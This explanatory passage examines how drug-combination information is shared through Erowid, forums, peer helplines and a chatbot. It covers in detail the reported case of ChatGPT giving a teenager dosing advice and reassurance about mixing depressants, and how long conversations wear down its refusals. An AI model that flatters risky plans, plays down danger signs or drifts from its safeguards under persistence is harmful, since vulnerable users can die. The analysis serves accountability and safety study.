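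Erowid's reviewers reject reports that are unreadable, seem invented, leave the drug unclear or only list what someone did while high. They also decline repetitive accounts of common drugs. By October 2002 they had reviewed 10,719 reports and published 4,527 (42%), and another 6,797 were waiting. By November 2015, Erowid had received over 100,000 reports and published over 24,000. In its current instructions, Erowid warns that a review can take a year or more and forbids anyone to feed the reports into an AI system without written permission.

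The reviewers' most distinctive rule is "Describe Your Experience, Not Mine." They change a sentence such as "Mescaline gives you body tingles" to "Mescaline gives me body tingles", and rephrase general advice as one person's lesson. This is a good way to keep readers from taking one person's experience as a general rule. Readers still have to remember that someone else's "I felt fine" is almost no guide to what will happen to them.

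### What an experience report can show

One credible report is enough to suggest that an effect can happen. Several independent reports are stronger evidence, particularly if the writers didn't expect the effect, but even these rarely prove that the combination caused it. Most people haven't had their drugs tested, and some "MDMA" at the English festivals was really N-ethylpentylone, so a report about MDMA with alcohol could describe a different drug with alcohol.

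Reports can't show how often an effect happens, because nobody knows how many people took the same combination and wrote nothing. Suppose 10,000 people take the same two drugs together. One hundred have a seizure and survive, ten others die, and the remaining 9,890 have an uneventful night. If one in ten of the seizure survivors writes a report, but only one in a hundred of those with an uneventful night does, the archive will receive about 109 reports, none of them from the people who died. About 9% of the reports will describe a seizure, although the true rate was 1%.

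So an archive can exaggerate a frightening but survivable effect and miss a fatal one. Different invented numbers could make seizures look rarer than they are, for instance if people who ended up in hospital were ashamed to write about it. Erowid's selection of reports makes counting harder still. It turns away repetitive reports, which removes accounts of ordinary nights, and keeps some alarming ones out of public view in a category called the "Cellar". According to Erowid's 2002 article, these can include a report of a hospital visit with no verifiable details, or one about a rare combination that reviewers don't find credible.

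These editorial decisions are reasonable, but they make the absence of a bad report very weak evidence of safety. Erowid partly makes up for this by documenting deaths and hospitalisations and discussing dangerous interactions elsewhere on its site. Readers should check those pages before they read positive reports of the same combination.

### What researchers have found in the posts

For *Harm reduction and knowledge exchange*, Soussan and Kjellgren (2014) read 13,082 posts about new psychoactive drugs, which are often sold as legal substitutes for banned ones. The posts came from 60 threads, the 20 with the most posts on each of Bluelight, Drugs-Forum and Legal Highs Forum. They labelled what people discussed and grouped the labels into 51 topics, then into four themes: facts about the drug, how to take it, what it felt like, and support and safety.

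The most common theme was what the drug felt like. Some members wanted to combine drugs for a stronger experience, including one who asked about taking three stimulants "in one go". Others warned about combinations, and one explained that serotonin release made a plan unsafe. Soussan and Kjellgren conclude that the discussions were mainly about safety and not about recruiting new users, though they accept that the information could increase drug use. They chose the threads with the most posts, which excluded questions that nobody answered, so their sample may make the forums look better than they are.

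Their data also show how quickly forum members can notice a new drug. For 22 of the 25 drugs with dates for both the first forum thread and the first report to the EU's drugs agency, the thread came first, sometimes by years. An early thread may contain only speculation, but for a drug that no chart has rated, it may be the only place where people discuss combining it.

A much larger span of time doesn't necessarily give better evidence about mixing. Chary, Yi and Manini (2018), in *Candyflipping and Other Combinations*, used software to analyse 9,289 posts made between 1996 and 2016 on Lycaeum, another drug forum. ("Candyflipping" means combining LSD and MDMA.) For each post, they gave a drug a value of +1 if the post mentioned it and −1 if it didn't. The score for a pair was then:

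*r* = (posts mentioning both or neither − posts mentioning only one) / all posts

They compared the scores with those from 10,000 random shuffles of the data and identified 183 combinations. Of these, 44 had never been studied directly but resembled pairs that had, and three had no precedent in the literature.

Under this formula, two drugs that each appeared in 50 posts, but never in the same one, would still score about 0.98, because nearly every other post mentions neither. Comparing the scores with shuffled data corrects for this only if the shuffling preserves how often each drug was mentioned. Even a genuine link doesn't show that anyone took the two drugs together, because, as Chary and colleagues acknowledge, a post may mention them to compare them or to warn against mixing them. The analysis also found no significant link between DMT and monoamine oxidase inhibitors, the well-known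 combination in the psychedelic brew ayahuasca. Researchers can use the study to find pairs to investigate, but not to determine which pairs are common or dangerous.

Asking people directly avoids some of this ambiguity. *Best practices for first psychedelic experiences* (Kruger, Mersereau and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 581 adults who had used psychedelics, recruited at a festival in Michigan and through newsletters and social media. Participants wrote in their own words which drugs a beginner should not combine. They advised against mixing psychedelics with alcohol, stimulants, antidepressants and opioids, and some advised against mixing psychedelics at all.

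The researchers found no harmful suggestions in the responses. That is encouraging, but experienced people may be more careful when answering a survey about safety than when chatting at night. The advice "Don't mix with antidepressants" should also come with the earlier warning against stopping the antidepressant in order to take the drug.

### Respecting a choice without softening the warning

Drug forums generally assume that readers will decide for themselves. Bluelight says it neither condemns nor condones drug use, but also that there is "no truly safe way to use drugs". Boothroyd and Lewis, in *Online Drug Scenes and Harm Reduction From Below as Phronesis*, describe what members build together as practical wisdom, which is knowledge of how to act in particular circumstances. This fits a good thread, in which someone asks what other medicines the poster takes before answering.

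But practical wisdom is a poor guide to dangers that most members have never experienced, so Blue's members also used short rules such as "do not mix two depressants". Such rules have to be instructions, which Erowid's reviewers edit out of personal reports. First-person language suits an account of how a mixture felt, but a warning about breathing should be an instruction, because "I wouldn't do it myself" sounds like a personal preference.

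### Confident errors, bravado and slow replies

Blue's rule against sharing uncertain information doesn't stop people who are confident but wrong. The server relied on its experts to catch them, but it awarded the expert title partly for presenting information cautiously. Gilles received the title after three months of mostly quoting approved sources and giving general safety advice. That seems a good habit to reward, but it doesn't show whether someone can judge an unfamiliar combination. Daath tests everyone who joins, but only on the basics.

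Bravado is harder to correct because the story may be true. One of Erowid's reviewers was dispirited by how often people described destructive drug use as wonderful recreation. Blue banned bragging, and its experts reminded each other that they couldn't warn against a large amount one night and then boast of taking more on another. But a moderator told Gilles that he described his own heavy use only on a small private server. The ban reduces the pressure to imitate, but it also makes experienced members look more careful than they are, both to other members and to researchers who study public posts.

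The work also wears people out. Blue's members sent up to 5,000 messages a day, and the experts blamed themselves when friends ignored their advice. Several wanted a break in February 2021, after two members expressed suicidal thoughts. Their new rules limited how much help they would offer. They would advise against self-destructive use, but if the person persisted, they would say only that such comments were unacceptable. The atmosphere improved within weeks, although that doesn't show the people in trouble were any safer.

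Reddit's moderators have similar staffing problems. One told Wang and colleagues that new recruits need to be active at least four days a week and know something about drugs and harm reduction. Automatic replies can provide a reference when nobody is available, and one moderator wanted software to flag posts about interactions for a person to review. None of the studies here measured how long people wait for a correct answer about mixing. For someone who has already taken both drugs, even an hour may be too long, and a forum should tell them to get live or emergency help before discussing the pharmacology.

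### When the platform removes the warning

Reddit's AutoModerator can also remove useful posts, because it matches words or patterns chosen by moderators and often fails to account for context. It can fail to distinguish a request for heroin on holiday from an account of having taken heroin on holiday. It removed one person's question about how long a drug stays in the blood because the wording resembled a forbidden discussion of drug tests. Moderators can restore a post, but they may not notice the removal in time. Some told Wang and colleagues that they didn't fully understand rules written by their predecessors.

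Sometimes the company that runs a platform removes a whole community. Gomes and Sultan (2024), in *Problematizing content moderation by social media platforms*, report that Facebook deleted Sesh Safety, a harm-reduction group with 50,000 members, in 2018 and declined to explain why. The group had its own moderators to remove drug sales. Platforms have also deleted posts by The Loop. When Release, the drugs charity where Gomes works, added "drugs" to its account name, Instagram stopped recommending the account until the charity edited older posts.

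Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, prohibited users from admitting to personal drug use without acknowledging help to combat it. This rule would bar many of the accounts that Erowid publishes, including "I mixed these two and ended up in hospital". TikTok's rules allowed recovery stories and arguments for changing drug laws, but did not clearly protect posts about safer use.

The companies have good reason to restrict drug sales. Sourcing was among the most common violations in the Reddit interviews, and in one thread that Soussan and Kjellgren read, a member who asked where to buy a drug was told, "you have an email." But a company can ban sales and still let members say that two drugs are dangerous together. Reddit's exception for testing kits shows that a company can distinguish between sales and safety information. Even Reddit's ban on discussing sellers may have a drawback, since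 one moderator believed that reviews had helped people identify bad batches.

Some communities keep their warnings out of reach of a platform's rules by running their own sites. Daath does this and refuses advertising from shops that sell drugs or related products, so its funding has to come from elsewhere. VICE's *How ‘Bluelight’ Became a Life-Saving Encyclopedia of Drug Info* reports that a professional gambler's money kept Bluelight running in its early years and that the forum later raised funds from members. Fewer people may come across a warning on an independent site than in a large Facebook group.

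### Do people act on what they read?

Some individual accounts describe forums giving people useful information. In *That would be such a game changer*, a 45-year-old man told interviewers that he had learned about a new kind of fentanyl from Reddit months before it reached his area, though he wanted more local information. One of the Reddit moderators described warning the public about unusually potent toxic drugs on the market. These accounts show that warnings can reach people early, but they don't show whether those people took less, avoided a combination or stayed out of hospital.

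Most of the research describes posts and the people who manage them. Móró and Rácz acknowledge that many of the practices they recommend are unproven. Reading more threads won't show whether they work, because a person who never returns after asking about a mixture may have followed the advice, ignored it without harm, or died.

Researchers could learn more by recording a question and its replies, then contacting the person who asked a few days later to find out what they took and whether anything went wrong. Some people would not answer, and those who had been harmed might be the least likely to, but this would still be better than judging a warning by how many members agreed with it.

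Moderators could also test whether several members are more persuasive than one removal notice. They could immediately warn everyone who posts about a dangerous mixture, then randomly leave each thread open or close it. If people whose threads stayed open were less likely to report taking the mixture, moderators would have a much better reason to leave such posts up.

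## Live support for someone who has already mixed drugs

Once someone has taken two drugs, it is too late to advise them not to mix, and the helper has to find out whether they are in danger now. The helper can't learn this from a combination chart, because a person may be fine after taking a "Dangerous" pair or unconscious after a "Low Risk" one. *Drug overdose*, from Australia's public health information service Healthdirect, lists signs of a depressant overdose that anyone in the room could notice, such as shallow or irregular breathing, gurgling sounds and a pale or clammy face. The person may be awake but unable to respond. Most live helpers, though, have only typed messages or a voice on the phone.

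What the person took still matters because it affects how paramedics treat them and whether they are likely to get worse. A drug they swallowed recently may not have reached its full effect.

### Who answers in TripSit's chat

TripSit's volunteers mostly help by text. About four years after the network started, 30 of them were handling 10 to 50 cases a day, according to Mic's *There's a Team of Heroes Who Will Take Care of You*. The Daily Beast's *Tripping Too Hard?* (2016) lists LSD, cannabis, MDMA, amphetamines and alcohol as the drugs that most often brought people there. Most of these people were frightened but in no physical danger.

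According to its application form, TripSit requires volunteers to be over 18 and regularly present in the chat, but a basic knowledge of drugs and how they interact is only "highly preferred". Applicants are asked how long they have already been helping in the support room, and what they would do if someone asked a dangerous question and they didn't know the answer. The second question is probably the most useful, and the right answer, given in TripSit's orientation guide, is to pass the person's question to a colleague.

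Volunteers are expected to help before they apply, so someone in trouble may be talking to a helper who hasn't been selected yet. Staff supervise these helpers from a separate channel.

TripSit's *About* states that the volunteers are not trained professionals and that the chat does not replace medical help. It also announces a "zero tolerance policy" on any discussion of suicide. This seems to conflict with TripSit's guide for helpers, which explains how to calm suicidal people and when to direct them to a suicide hotline.

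### The man in the pub

The Daily Dot reports that one 26 December a man wrote in the chat that he had taken a large number of Xanax tablets, was drinking heavily in a pub and hoped never to wake up. Xanax, a benzodiazepine, and alcohol are both depressants.

A volunteer messaged him, worked out that he was in the UK, and got his name, location and phone number. She gave these to a second volunteer, who called an ambulance while the first volunteer talked to him over Skype from the other side of the world. He became anxious when he learned that help was coming. She reminded him how hard people had worked to help him, and stayed on the call until she heard a paramedic say his name.

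Dividing the work meant nobody had to leave him to make a phone call. Switching from text to Skype let the volunteer hear him. Most importantly, she got his location while he could still give it. In 2003, people in an unrelated chat room had watched Brandon Vedas, a 21-year-old American, take a fatal mixture of drugs on his webcam. Some urged him on. When others realised he had overdosed, they argued about calling 911 and tried to find out where he lived, but he died before anyone got help to him.

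The Daily Dot credits the volunteers with saving the man in the pub. They may well have, though nobody can know what would have happened without them. Phoning the pub as well might have got someone to him sooner.

Hoftiezer, TripSit's founder, told The Daily Dot that its volunteers had called ambulances but never the police. This may reassure people, but a volunteer can't control who turns up. The *24/7 Helpline FAQ* from Samaritans, a US suicide-prevention charity, warns callers that police will come with the ambulance.

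### TripSit's emergency instructions

TripSit's guide tells helpers to greet the person calmly, preferably in their own words instead of the chat bot's. They should also ask about every drug the person has taken, even if only one seems to be causing the problem, so that they learn of any combination. If an overdose is possible, the helper should establish whether it is just a panic attack and, if not, "recommend nothing other than seeking immediate medical attention".

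Ruling out an overdose is the hard part of live support. TripSit's *Emergency Procedure*, which is marked as unfinished, says it is "impossible and unethical" for volunteers to diagnose whether someone has overdosed, except in obvious cases. It suggests that people who can't tell should read two guides, then contact a health line or get medical care if they are still unsure. Someone who may have taken a dangerous combination shouldn't be reading guides first. TripSit's *Overdose* gives better advice, which is to contact emergency services when in doubt.

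Some of the guide is unsafe. It says that a high dose of 25I-NBOMe, a synthetic psychedelic, isn't dangerous and that helpers shouldn't alarm someone who has taken one. That drug has killed people, and the overdose page tells readers to seek medical attention immediately after an NBOMe overdose. The guide also advises against suggesting "harder drugs", usually benzodiazepines, unless the situation "is considered an emergency" or is too severe for the helper to handle. But an emergency is the worst time to suggest another depressant, especially to someone who may have been drinking.

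The advice on tone is for helpers to stay positive, avoid words such as "panic" and "death", and remember that their main aim is reassurance. This makes sense for a frightened person on LSD, but someone who has mixed alcohol with a benzodiazepine and feels fine may need to be more worried.

If a person doesn't respond, refuses advice or needs medical care, TripSit's staff may block them from posting and leave a note such as "Call EMS immediately" (emergency medical services). The orientation guide advises staff to check with colleagues first. Blocking prevents the chat from becoming a substitute for an ambulance, but it also removes the volunteers' main way of noticing that the person has got worse. The volunteer on Skype stayed in contact instead, which is the better model.

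### Fireside Project and its callers' accounts

Fireside Project, a US non-profit, runs a phone and text line for people during and after psychedelic experiences. The line excludes alcohol, benzodiazepines, heroin, fentanyl and GHB, according to its *Psychedelic Support Line* page, and an earlier version of the page directed anyone actively suicidal to 988, the US crisis line. The man in the pub would have been outside the line's scope on both counts. Callers do mix drugs, most often psilocybin (the drug in magic mushrooms) with cannabis, according to Fireside Project's *Research*. But we can't learn much about mixing depressants from the line's results.

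Fireside's volunteers complete 50 hours of training. In *Reducing the Harms of Nonclinical Psychedelics Use Through a Peer-Support Telephone Helpline*, Pleet, White and colleagues (2023) evaluated the volunteers' work using an anonymous survey. Fireside texted the survey to 4,047 callers one day after their conversations, and 848 (about 21%) replied. White founded Fireside, so he has an interest in the results.

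| Callers' answer | Share of the 848 |
|---|---|
| The conversation reduced their distress | 65.9% |
| Without it, they might have come to physical or emotional harm | 29.3% |
| Without it, they might have called 911 | 12.5% |
| Without it, they might have gone to an emergency room | 10.8% |

Callers are the best judges of whether they felt calmer, but they are much worse at judging what would have happened without the call. The drug wearing off could also have calmed them. People who ended up in hospital may have been less likely to reply. If none of the people who didn't reply would have called 911, the share who would have called falls from 12.5% to 2.6% (106 of 4,047).

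A deeper problem with the last two rows is that avoiding an ambulance is good only if the person didn't need one, and the study included no medical follow-up to check. Fireside Project nevertheless uses the study to claim that its service has averted 3,500 emergency calls and visits and saved nearly $40 million.

*What 25,000 conversations with a psychedelic helpline show about who seeks help* (Dolan, 2026) describes a larger dataset of 25,419 conversations from April 2021 to February 2026. Half lasted about six minutes or less. Only 10.9% led to a completed survey, and 86.6% of respondents said they would definitely call again, which measures satisfaction, not safety.

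Fireside also presents emergencies as rare. Its figures for the five most common drugs add up to 51 conversations out of 15,475 (0.33%) that led to 911 or 988. But Dolan reports that 11.6% of all conversations fell outside the line's scope, including medical crises that volunteers redirected to those same services. If the volunteers didn't record a drug for those callers, the 0.33% leaves them out.

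Some studies of support lines use better measures. *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures* reviews nine studies of suicide phone lines, several of which used standard questions about distress or suicidal thoughts before and after the call. A University of California study now under way follows people before and after psychedelic experiences and records whether they called Fireside and found it helpful. It could compare callers with non-callers, but people in more trouble are more likely to call, which could skew the comparison.

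### Staying on the line while someone uses alone

An overdose-response line connects people with a helper before anything goes wrong. *Predictors of overdose response hotline use* traces these services to an informal practice called spotting, in which people ask someone they trust to supervise them remotely while they take drugs. Using alone at home is a large part of the overdose problem. According to Canadian data in *Perspectives of key interest groups regarding supervised Consumption sites*, 78% of acute toxicity events among people who aren't homeless happen in private homes.

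Canada's National Overdose Response Service (NORS) opened in December 2020. *Implementing Canada's first national virtual phone based overdose prevention service* (Rioux, Taplay and colleagues, 2024) reports that people who use drugs helped to set it up and that peers answer the calls. The caller gives a location and agrees on an emergency plan, which may mean sending a friend, a relative or an ambulance. The operator stays on the phone while the caller takes the drug, and activates the plan if there is an overdose. This is a good arrangement because the caller has consented to help, and the operator has the location, before an overdose happens.

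*Association of drug overdoses and user characteristics* (Viste, Rioux and colleagues, 2023) analyses operators' logs of 6,528 calls up to April 2023, of which 3,994 were for supervised drug use. Operators sent an ambulance to 65 overdoses and the caller's chosen contact to another 12. They handled 24 more by coaching the caller to breathe. They recorded no deaths and only three false call-outs.

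This is stronger evidence than a satisfaction survey, because operators recorded events as well as opinions and followed up after every overdose they knew about. It can't show how many people would have died without the line. Even with no deaths among 77 overdoses, the true death rate could be as high as about 4%. Operators might also have missed overdoses that began after the caller hung up.

The published overdose rate of 1.2% also understates the rate for supervised use, because it includes calls about mental health and other matters. Among calls for supervised use, 1.8% (72 of 3,994) involved an overdose.

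Mixing opioids with methamphetamine appears to have raised the risk of overdose. Five of the 52 calls involving both drugs (9.6%) ended in an overdose that needed someone to attend, compared with 2.1% of opioid calls overall. But a few people made a large share of the calls. Gender-diverse callers, about five people judging by their 1,070 calls at an average of 212.8 each, had 22 of the 77 overdoses. One or two frequent callers could therefore account for much of the difference between the two rates. Only ten calls involved an opioid with another depressant, too few to draw conclusions about that combination.

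### What the helper has to judge

A helper first needs to judge whether the person's account is reliable. Someone may forget a drink, hide a drug or have bought something other than what the seller claimed. Ferreira (2026), in *Scientists Analyzed Thousands of Psychedelic Trips. They Found Something Disturbing*, reports that some Fireside callers said facilitators had deliberately given them extra drugs without consent, so even an honest list can be wrong. TripSit's guide also warns that people may misjudge their own tolerance. A helper can ask the same question again later, and should take a changed answer as a possible sign of confusion. It is safest to assume the person has taken at least what they admit to.

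The helper also has to notice whether the person is slowing down. On the phone, signs may include slurred words, longer pauses or a gurgling sound. A third of Fireside's conversations took place by text, where a long gap could mean that the person has passed out or has just stepped away. Vedas's typing became erratic before he died, but Mic also quotes a teenager on mushrooms who wrote that he had "lost my language", which can happen in a bad trip without any physical danger. Comparing new messages with the person's earlier ones helps, and switching to a voice call helps more.

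Another person in the room can make this much easier, but 66.3% of callers were alone in the Fireside conversations where volunteers recorded the setting. If somebody else is there, the helper should speak to them and ask whether the person who took the drugs will wake, how they are breathing, and whether their lips or fingertips are blue. Even an untrained friend can see these signs, which an expert reading messages cannot. TripSit also advises the friend to unlock the front door and write down all drugs and medicines for the paramedics.

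The hardest decision is whether to call an ambulance against the person's wishes. *Suicide Calls*, Nightline Association guidance on how listening lines handle suicidal callers, describes helplines that ask for consent before calling an ambulance and, at the very least, tell the caller what they are doing. As soon as a caller mentions suicide, some explain that they may break confidentiality if the caller is at immediate risk and gives a location. This is honest, but a caller who doesn't want an ambulance may then withhold their location.

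Fear of arrest is a common reason people refuse to call for help. TripSit suggests reminding them that most regions have a Good Samaritan law, which gives some legal protection to those who do. The protection varies by place, so a helper who doesn't know where someone is shouldn't promise it.

Someone who is incoherent or can't be woken can't meaningfully refuse help, so the helper should call emergency services. The decision is harder when an alert person refuses, because calling anyway may bring police and lead them to withhold their location next time. But if they have mixed depressants and are getting drowsier, the helper should still call, because by the time it is clearly an emergency, they may be unable to say where they are.

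### Do volunteers delay medical care?

Someone who contacts a volunteer may put off calling an ambulance, and an untrained volunteer may tell them they are fine. TripSit replies that critics, including experts in news reports, confuse a bad trip with a medical emergency. The volunteers add that they don't try to replace doctors and that some people have nobody else to ask.

The first part of this reply is weak because a person can have a bad trip and a medical emergency at once, and TripSit admits that its volunteers can't reliably tell the two apart. The last part is much better, because a volunteer who persuades someone to call an ambulance gets them care sooner if they would never have called one otherwise.

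Critics of overdose-response lines are also concerned about response times, since an operator on the phone can't give naloxone. Viste and colleagues reply that nobody had died on the line, but accept that they need more data. A staffed drug consumption room would be safer for many callers, but for someone who would otherwise use alone, the line should be compared with having nobody there at all.

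None of these evaluations measured whether volunteers cause more delay than they prevent, which depends on what people would have done without them. The 12.5% of Fireside respondents who might have called 911 may have avoided an unnecessary ambulance, or their care may have been delayed. Fireside already texts callers the next day, so it could ask whether they later needed medical treatment. TripSit's bot already creates a report for each case, and volunteers could add the time between the first sign of danger and the call for an ambulance.

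## ChatGPT and the death of Sam Nelson

ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, answers within seconds at any hour, which no volunteer service can promise. Sam Nelson, a student in California, asked it about drugs for 18 months. He died on 31 May 2025, aged 19, after taking alcohol, Xanax and kratom, a herbal product with opioid-like effects.

Most of what we know about the conversations comes from SFGATE's *A Calif. teen trusted ChatGPT for drug advice* (January 2026), which includes extracts from chat logs that Nelson's mother, Leila Turner-Scott, gave the news site. Most later reports describe the lawsuit that she and his stepfather, Angus Scott, filed on 12 May 2026, so they present the plaintiffs' side.

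### From refusal to encouragement

On 19 November 2023, Nelson asked ChatGPT how much kratom would give him a strong high. He said he didn't want to overdose and had found little information online. ChatGPT refused to give any information about using substances and told him to see a health professional. He replied, "Hopefully I don't overdose then," and closed the tab.

Nelson had recently started a psychology degree at UC Merced. He got good grades and had plenty of friends, but in his chat logs he also described anxiety, depression and heavy drug use. He asked ChatGPT about homework, computer problems, arguments with friends and, repeatedly, drugs. According to Ars Technica's *Will I be OK?* (2026), his parents say he once assured his mother that ChatGPT "had to be right" because it could draw on the whole internet.

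By early 2025 he was getting very different answers. In February, he asked about taking a high dose of Xanax with cannabis, and ChatGPT replied that this wasn't safe. After a short exchange in which he changed "high" to "moderate", it suggested a type of cannabis and a limit for the Xanax. A person who had read both versions of the question would have had good reason to doubt the second.

In another conversation, Nelson wanted to hallucinate on cough syrup. ChatGPT planned the amounts around how intoxicated he wanted to get and suggested music. Nearly ten hours later, he said he might take far more next time. ChatGPT praised the idea and told him, "You're showing good harm reduction instincts", which a harm-reduction worker might say to someone who had decided to take less.

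ChatGPT's replies also became affectionate. When Nelson fondly thanked it for an answer about Xanax and alcohol, it said it loved him too and told him to stay safe.

### The last two weeks

On 17 May 2025, a friend used Nelson's account to ask about a possible Xanax overdose. The friend wrote that Nelson had taken a huge number of tablets the night before and now had a headache so bad that he couldn't type. ChatGPT correctly described this as a life-threatening emergency and urged him to get help.

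The conversation then went on for ten hours. ChatGPT kept warning about the amounts, but it also advised Nelson on lowering his tolerance so that Xanax would affect him more strongly, and told him that Xanax could relieve nausea from kratom. Later he seems to have taken both. He asked whether the mixture could blur his vision, and said he didn't want to hear about the dangers because they would worry him. ChatGPT mentioned that the drugs might be depressing his nervous system, but called the symptom normal and said it would probably wear off.

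It did wear off. But Craig Smolin, a toxicologist at UC San Francisco, told SFGATE that the blurred vision could have been a sign of Nelson's nervous system starting to shut down. Smolin said he would have told Nelson that the worry was justified and that he couldn't answer without discussing the dangers.

By then Nelson had told his mother about his problems with alcohol. On 30 May they went to a clinic, where he had a health screening and got a number to call for a psychiatrist. Shortly after midnight, he told ChatGPT that he had taken kratom and asked whether a little Xanax would help with the nausea. ChatGPT warned that the combination was dangerous and said to take Xanax only if he hadn't had alcohol or another depressant. It then suggested a dose, told him Xanax could "smooth out" the end of the high, and offered to discuss adding Benadryl, a sedating antihistamine, if he still felt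 sick later.

Turner-Scott found him that afternoon with blue lips. His stepfather called 911, but the paramedics couldn't save him.

The toxicology report found a fatal combination of alcohol, Xanax and kratom, which had probably depressed his nervous system until he stopped breathing. His blood alcohol was about one and a half times the usual US limit for driving. He had begun that night's conversation by asking about 7-OH, a much stronger drug related to kratom, so SFGATE says he may have taken that too.

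SFGATE concludes that Nelson did not follow ChatGPT's advice, since he had been drinking. That is a fair point in OpenAI's favour, but SFGATE doesn't establish whether he drank before or after the exchange. If he drank before it, ChatGPT might have found out by asking him directly. SFGATE also doesn't report how much Xanax he took, so we can't tell whether he stayed within the suggested amount.

### What the parents allege

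The parents' lawyers describe the last conversation in harsher terms than the extracts support. The table compares the logs with two accounts of the family's case: *Parents Sue OpenAI After ChatGPT Medical Advice Results in Overdose Death*, a press release from Tech Justice Law, one of the legal groups involved; and Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026).

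| Question | Chat logs, as SFGATE reports them | The family's case |
|---|---|---|
| Did ChatGPT warn him? | It called the mixture dangerous and told him not to add Xanax to alcohol | It gave no basic warning that the mixture could be fatal (Tech Justice Law) |
| Who brought up Xanax that night? | Nelson | ChatGPT "actively recommended" the mixture (Bloomberg Law) |
| Who brought up an amount? | ChatGPT | ChatGPT gave an "unprompted and lethal" recommendation (Tech Justice Law) |
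| Did it tell him to get medical help? | Not in the advice SFGATE quotes | No (Tech Justice Law) |

The first row is partly a matter of wording, because "dangerous" does not mean "fatal". But ABA Journal's *Parents accuse ChatGPT of assisting in son's drug-induced death* summarises the claim as advice given "without warning of risk", and the logs include warnings. According to Gizmodo, the family also acknowledges in the complaint that ChatGPT warned about mixing benzodiazepines with sedatives or opioids. It is also unproven that the suggested amount was lethal. The family's best point is that ChatGPT warned Nelson about combining drugs and then helped him do it anyway.

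In the lawsuit, the parents say ChatGPT began giving specific guidance on drugs after OpenAI launched a new model, GPT-4o, in 2024, according to Dataconomy's *Parents sue OpenAI after ChatGPT advice allegedly led to son's overdose* (2026). They accuse the company of knowingly weakening its safeguards (Daily Journal, *Parents sue OpenAI, claim ChatGPT encouraged drug use*) to keep people using the product (PPC Land, 2026). Chat logs can't show what OpenAI knew or intended, but internal documents might, if the case gets far enough for the family's lawyers to see them.

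OpenAI had evidence that the model was weak on health questions. SFGATE reports that on the company's own tests, the version Nelson used scored 32% on "realistic" health conversations and 0% on "hard" ones. Those are poor scores for a product that was giving people medical advice, but they don't mean that 68% of the answers in the realistic conversations were dangerous, because the tests graded replies on several criteria.

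### OpenAI's reply and the state of the case

OpenAI declined to answer SFGATE's detailed questions on the record. Its spokesperson, Kayla Wood, called the death heartbreaking and said the company designs its models to give factual information, refuse harmful requests or handle them safely, and encourage people to seek help offline. She said OpenAI was still improving how its models recognise and respond to distress, with advice from clinicians. The company has said the version of ChatGPT Nelson used is no longer available.

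Better recognition of distress might have helped on 17 May, when Nelson said he didn't want to worry. It would have helped less on the last night, when he calmly asked a practical question about nausea. Retiring the model stops it from giving more advice, but its replacement needs its own tests in long conversations. Retiring it also makes it harder for outsiders to put Nelson's questions to the old version and find out why it answered as it did.

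The parents are suing OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco Superior Court. They want damages and a pause in the rollout of ChatGPT Health, a service for uploading medical information, according to Insurance Journal's *California Suit Claims OpenAI Chatbot Gave Advice That Led to Fatal Overdose* (2026). Tech Justice Law wants the pause to last until scientific testing and independent oversight show the service is safe. No outlet appears to have reported a ruling by early December 2026.

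Whether AI companies are legally liable for harming their customers is still fairly open. Vincent Joralemon, who directs a law and policy centre at Berkeley, told SFGATE in January that no one had yet won a clear victory against an AI company in such a case. He added that courts were increasingly willing to treat AI systems as products and let negligence claims proceed. OpenAI has argued in court that product liability law shouldn't cover ChatGPT.

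Turner-Scott also testified to Congress that ChatGPT had assured her son the combination was safe, the Indian newspaper Mathrubhumi reported in September 2026. ChatGPT's last reply contained no such assurance, though its answer about blurred vision two weeks earlier came close. According to NDTV's *ChatGPT, A Deadly Drug Mix, The Death Of A Teen* (2026), she asked Congress who is responsible when a chatbot gives dangerously wrong advice.

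### How a long conversation can wear down a refusal

OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. This can happen because a language model writes each reply by continuing the text it has been given, which includes the conversation so far and, in some products, material from earlier conversations. Safety training makes a refusal a likely continuation in certain situations but doesn't guarantee one.

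A warning may be a large part of the text early in a conversation, but a few hours later it is a small part, surrounded by jokes, thanks and advice the model has already given. Models tend to continue the patterns in a conversation, so each helpful answer makes another one more likely. The person may also ask for only slightly more each time, so a request the model would have refused as an opening question can look like a small follow-up.

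Training can add to this. Developers often train chatbots on people's ratings of their replies, and people tend to like replies that agree with them. If someone asks not to hear about the dangers, the agreeable reply leaves them out.

Persistence matters even if the safeguards don't weaken at all. Suppose a chatbot wrongly gives in to 2% of risky requests, independently each time. Over 100 requests, the chance that it gives in at least once is

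1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

The 2% is invented, but somebody who asks about drugs for 18 months has many chances to get a bad answer. The requests also aren't independent in practice, because a bad answer stays in the conversation and influences later ones.

Judging from Nelson's logs, more than one of these things seems to have happened. The conversation on 17 May began with an excellent warning and got worse over ten hours, which fits OpenAI's explanation. But in February, ChatGPT changed its answer after only a short exchange, so conversation length can't be the only cause. His earlier chats may have contributed, since SFGATE reports that his stored history was full and heavily influenced the replies. The model also changed between 2023 and 2025, as his parents point out. OpenAI could separate these causes by putting the same questions to both models, with and without his history.

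### What a peer service would have done differently

ChatGPT's non-judgmental tone was not the problem. Peer services use the same tone so that people will admit what they have taken, and Nelson told ChatGPT a great deal. Stating a risk and then giving advice was not necessarily wrong either, since Northern Ireland's Public Health Agency does the same in its leaflet.

The agency warns against taking more drugs to help with a comedown, and it lists opioids with "downers" as an especially risky mixture. ChatGPT suggested that Nelson add Xanax, a second depressant, when he had already taken a drug with opioid-like effects. Even a short leaflet with the agency's warnings would have given him better guidance.

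ChatGPT also told Nelson to avoid Xanax if he had been drinking, but didn't ask whether he had, which was the most important question. That left a possibly intoxicated 19-year-old to apply the instruction correctly. The Loop's staff asked festival visitors what they had drunk and which medicines they took before advising them. ChatGPT did at least mention the third drug, which a chart of drug pairs can't do. But it should have asked about alcohol, and also about 7-OH, because Nelson had just brought it up.

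Nelson was at his family's home, and his mother had taken him to a clinic the day before. Advising him to wake someone might have helped more than anything else in the conversation. Tech Justice Law says ChatGPT instead encouraged him to go to a dark, quiet room.

When the man in the pub took Xanax with alcohol, TripSit's volunteers got him an ambulance and stayed with him until it came. An operator on Canada's overdose line would have had an address and an emergency plan, and would have treated silence as a warning sign. ChatGPT ended its last reply by inviting Nelson to write again if he still felt sick, and there was no follow-up when he didn't write.

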